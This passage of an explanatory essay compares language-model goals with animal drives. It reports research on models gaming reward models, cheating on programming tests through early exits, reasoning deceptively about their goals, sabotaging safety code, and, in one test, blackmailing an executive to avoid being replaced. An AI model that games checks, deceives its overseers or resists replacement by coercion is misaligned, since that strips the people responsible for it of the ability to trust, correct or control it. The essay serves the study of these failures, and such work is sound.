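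Corrective training may leave more misalignment in place than those figures show. According to Evans, models often became misaligned again after corrective training when a prompt resembled the original bad examples, much as an animal's extinguished response can return in a different chamber.

### The model that had read about reward models

A year before the persona paper, Marks led a larger team at Anthropic that deliberately gave a language model an unwanted goal. In post-training, developers often score answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The team invented 52 quirks that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents about the quirks, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the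 documents.

If the model had learned only forty-seven separate habits, it would not have shown the five new quirks, just as a habit of running could not have led Miller's rats to turn a wheel. The model seems to have learned something more general, and the obvious candidate is an aim to do whatever reward models score highly. This would be a case of pointing, in the terms Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019.

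Another possibility is that the model learned what kind of assistant it was supposed to be and acted accordingly, since the made-up documents presented exploiting the quirks as something that AI models trained this way do. Language models can act on a description of an assistant without any demonstrations. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German.

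A further document, in which reward models have begun to penalize chocolate but assistants still add it, could distinguish between the explanations. A model aiming for high scores should leave the chocolate out, while one playing the part of an assistant should keep adding it.

No model could have had a preference about these quirks before training, because the team had just invented them. But pre-training text is full of flatterers and of students who write what the examiner wants, so the model could have applied an existing disposition to something new. Jack Lindsey and colleagues later found that the model's features for the quirks were active in every conversation between a user and the Assistant, even on unrelated subjects, which suggests that the goal had become part of the Assistant's character.

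### Desperation and the token budget

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied something that looks more like a drive. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories in which a character felt that emotion, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. They subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left a distinctive pattern for each one. The patterns respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the pattern for fear gets stronger as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though only the number changes.

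The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the pattern for bliss (a correlation of 0.71) and to disfavor those that more strongly activated the pattern for hostility (−0.74).

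To test whether the patterns influenced the model's choices, the researchers artificially added them while the model read half of the activities. Adding the bliss pattern raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostility pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that used to tie with another would win about 77 per cent of the time with bliss added and 15 per cent with hostility added.

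The patterns also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, the model runs a fictional company's email, which reveals that an executive who is about to replace it with another AI is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of such scenarios. Adding the pattern for desperation raised that rate, and adding the one for calm lowered it. A moderate amount of the anger pattern also raised the rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

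According to Anthropic, the model inherited these patterns from pre-training, and post-training changed how readily each one activates. Sonnet 4.5's post-training made it more "broody" and "reflective" and less "enthusiastic". The drive-mapping account predicts this. The pattern for desperation activates when the model is using up its token budget, the amount of text it can process in a session. Hardly any character in a novel has worried about that, so the model seems to be applying an existing emotion to a new situation. In programming tasks that the model can't solve honestly, the same pattern strengthens with each failure, peaks when the model considers cheating, and subsides once the cheat works.

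This looks a lot like a drive being aroused and satisfied, but unlike hunger, the patterns represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is about to process or produce, whoever the emotion belongs to. The pattern for desperation also responds to the executive's desperate emails, whereas a rat doesn't get hungry by learning that another rat is hungry. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state belonging to the Assistant, though they note that the model could keep track of one by attending to earlier parts of the conversation. The patterns are best described as concepts that the model uses to predict what a character would do, which gives them some of the effects of drives.

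### How cheating spread, and what limited it

Betley's examples were artificial, and developers could avoid training on them. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in much more realistic training. They gave a model some documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that it appears to have passed. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, was possible.

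The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores got worse on every measure of misalignment, though it had been rewarded only for passing tests. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about half the time. Evans told Qureshi that it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the team had it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

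The most informative result came from telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misalignment on the other measures was 75 to 90 per cent lower. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. Lepper made a similar argument about the children who drew for a promised prize.

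Two models that got the same rewards for the same cheating behaved very differently afterwards, because their instructions gave the cheating different meanings. Predicting this difference required knowing what the models had already learned about people who cheat. This is good evidence that existing dispositions matter, but some misalignment remained, and Evans's group has found that models trained with an innocent explanation for bad behaviour can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training.

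The spread of misalignment also seems to depend on details that nobody fully understands. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, although it deceived people more and undermined oversight. Its "toxic persona" feature still became more active.

### Preferences that the earlier model didn't show

Some results fit the persona view less well. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone offers to flip a coin to decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads means a sum about dice, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water. The person's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variations, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The model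 it was built from, which had only been pre-trained, typically gave both results about equal chances.

So post-training created a preference that researchers could not detect beforehand, at least with this test, and it operates even when the model isn't speaking as the Assistant. Supporters of the persona view reply that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. This could be right, but a measurement would make it more convincing. Researchers could describe a kind and helpful assistant to the pre-trained model and ask which tasks that assistant would prefer. If the pre-trained model's answers matched Sonnet 4.5's choices, the preference would have a precursor, and only its spread to coin flips would be new.

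Researchers have also found some evidence of novelty inside the models. A few features exist only in post-trained models, and these often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions. In one study they made up less than 1 per cent of all features. Marks and colleagues warn that this may be an underestimate, because features left over from pre-training may be easier for current tools to interpret. Even a small proportion of features can matter, since a single feature was enough to make most of one model's answers malicious.

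Another finding by Evans's group is hard to explain as a model inferring its own character. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that might refer to owls. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although liking certain numbers is no evidence of liking owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same pre-trained model, and it also occurs in tiny networks that have never seen any language. The most likely explanation is that learning the first model's numbers moved the second model's weights closer to the first's, which changed its preference too. This isn't a new motive, since the second model could already name an owl as its favourite animal, but it shows that training can change a preference without changing what the model has reason to believe about its character.

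Evans has also suggested that reward-seeking may be partly separate from the Assistant character. A model that cheats on tests and then describes itself as helpful could be portraying a dishonest assistant, or training may have strengthened whatever earns reward without making it part of any character. Marks and colleagues describe a possible intermediate case, which they call a router. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, and so pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. The most extreme view is that the whole model is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth, that only pretends to be the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think current evidence counts against strong versions of this view, because outside conversations post-trained models mostly continue text much as pre-trained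 ones do.

Heavier post-training could change the balance between acquiring new goals and applying existing drives. Anthropic lists as an open question whether models with longer and more intensive post-training will be less like characters, and it expects the amount of post-training to keep growing. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they did not measure this.

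### Where the comparison with drives fails

Training can change a language model's existing dispositions as well as add to them, because both are stored in the same network and training can change every weight in it. By contrast, a rat that learns a lever no longer brings food still gets hungry. Vetter and colleagues found that training a model on harmful advice strengthened villainous features and weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant. A disposition can therefore guide what a model learns early in training and be gone by the end. An animal's drives help predict its behavior throughout its life, whereas a list of a model's dispositions may go out of date with each round of training.

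A model also doesn't need a reward circuit when people are using it. The training program supplies the rewards, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin.

A language model's old goal may not extinguish even if training continues. Common methods of reinforcement learning for language models compare several answers to the same request and strengthen the ones that scored above average. If pursuing the old goal neither raises nor lowers the score, this comparison gives the model no reason to drop it. Unlike a rat's stored value for a useless token, the goal could survive indefinitely simply because training never penalized it. Persistence is therefore much weaker evidence of an independent goal in a language model than in an animal.

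### Counting in sevens

An experiment to decide between the accounts would need a goal that no character in the training text is likely to have. For example, researchers could reward a model for office work, with extra reward whenever the final number of files in the folder is a multiple of seven. Before training, they would publish a list of existing dispositions that might attach to this goal, such as a wish to please people or a liking for order, along with the features that represent each one. This would keep anyone from choosing a drive to fit the results.

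Once the model reliably leaves the number of files at a multiple of seven, the researchers move it to unfamiliar software, where the actions it practised no longer work. They then tell some copies that nobody cares about the number of files any more, and in other copies they subtract the features on the list.

| What multiples of seven are to the model | Unfamiliar software | Told that nobody cares | Listed features subtracted |
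|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A way of pleasing people | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| An object for a liking for order | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| An independent goal | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Subtracting features can damage a model generally, so the researchers would also have to subtract random ones, as Vetter and colleagues did when adding features, and check that the model could still do its ordinary work. If it still counted in sevens, a critic could say that the disposition responsible was not on the list. Researchers could respond by changing the pre-training text, since dispositions learned there can clearly carry through post-training. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to that text made the eventual assistant behave worse. Researchers could pre-train several models on text with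 more or less about pleasing people, or about keeping things in order, and see whether the goal became stronger or weaker. If none of these changes made a difference, the case for a new motive would be fairly strong.

Researchers should run the whole experiment with both short and very long post-training. If the goal depended on an existing disposition after short training but not after long training, the persona selection model could be accurate for today's assistants but a poor guide to later ones.
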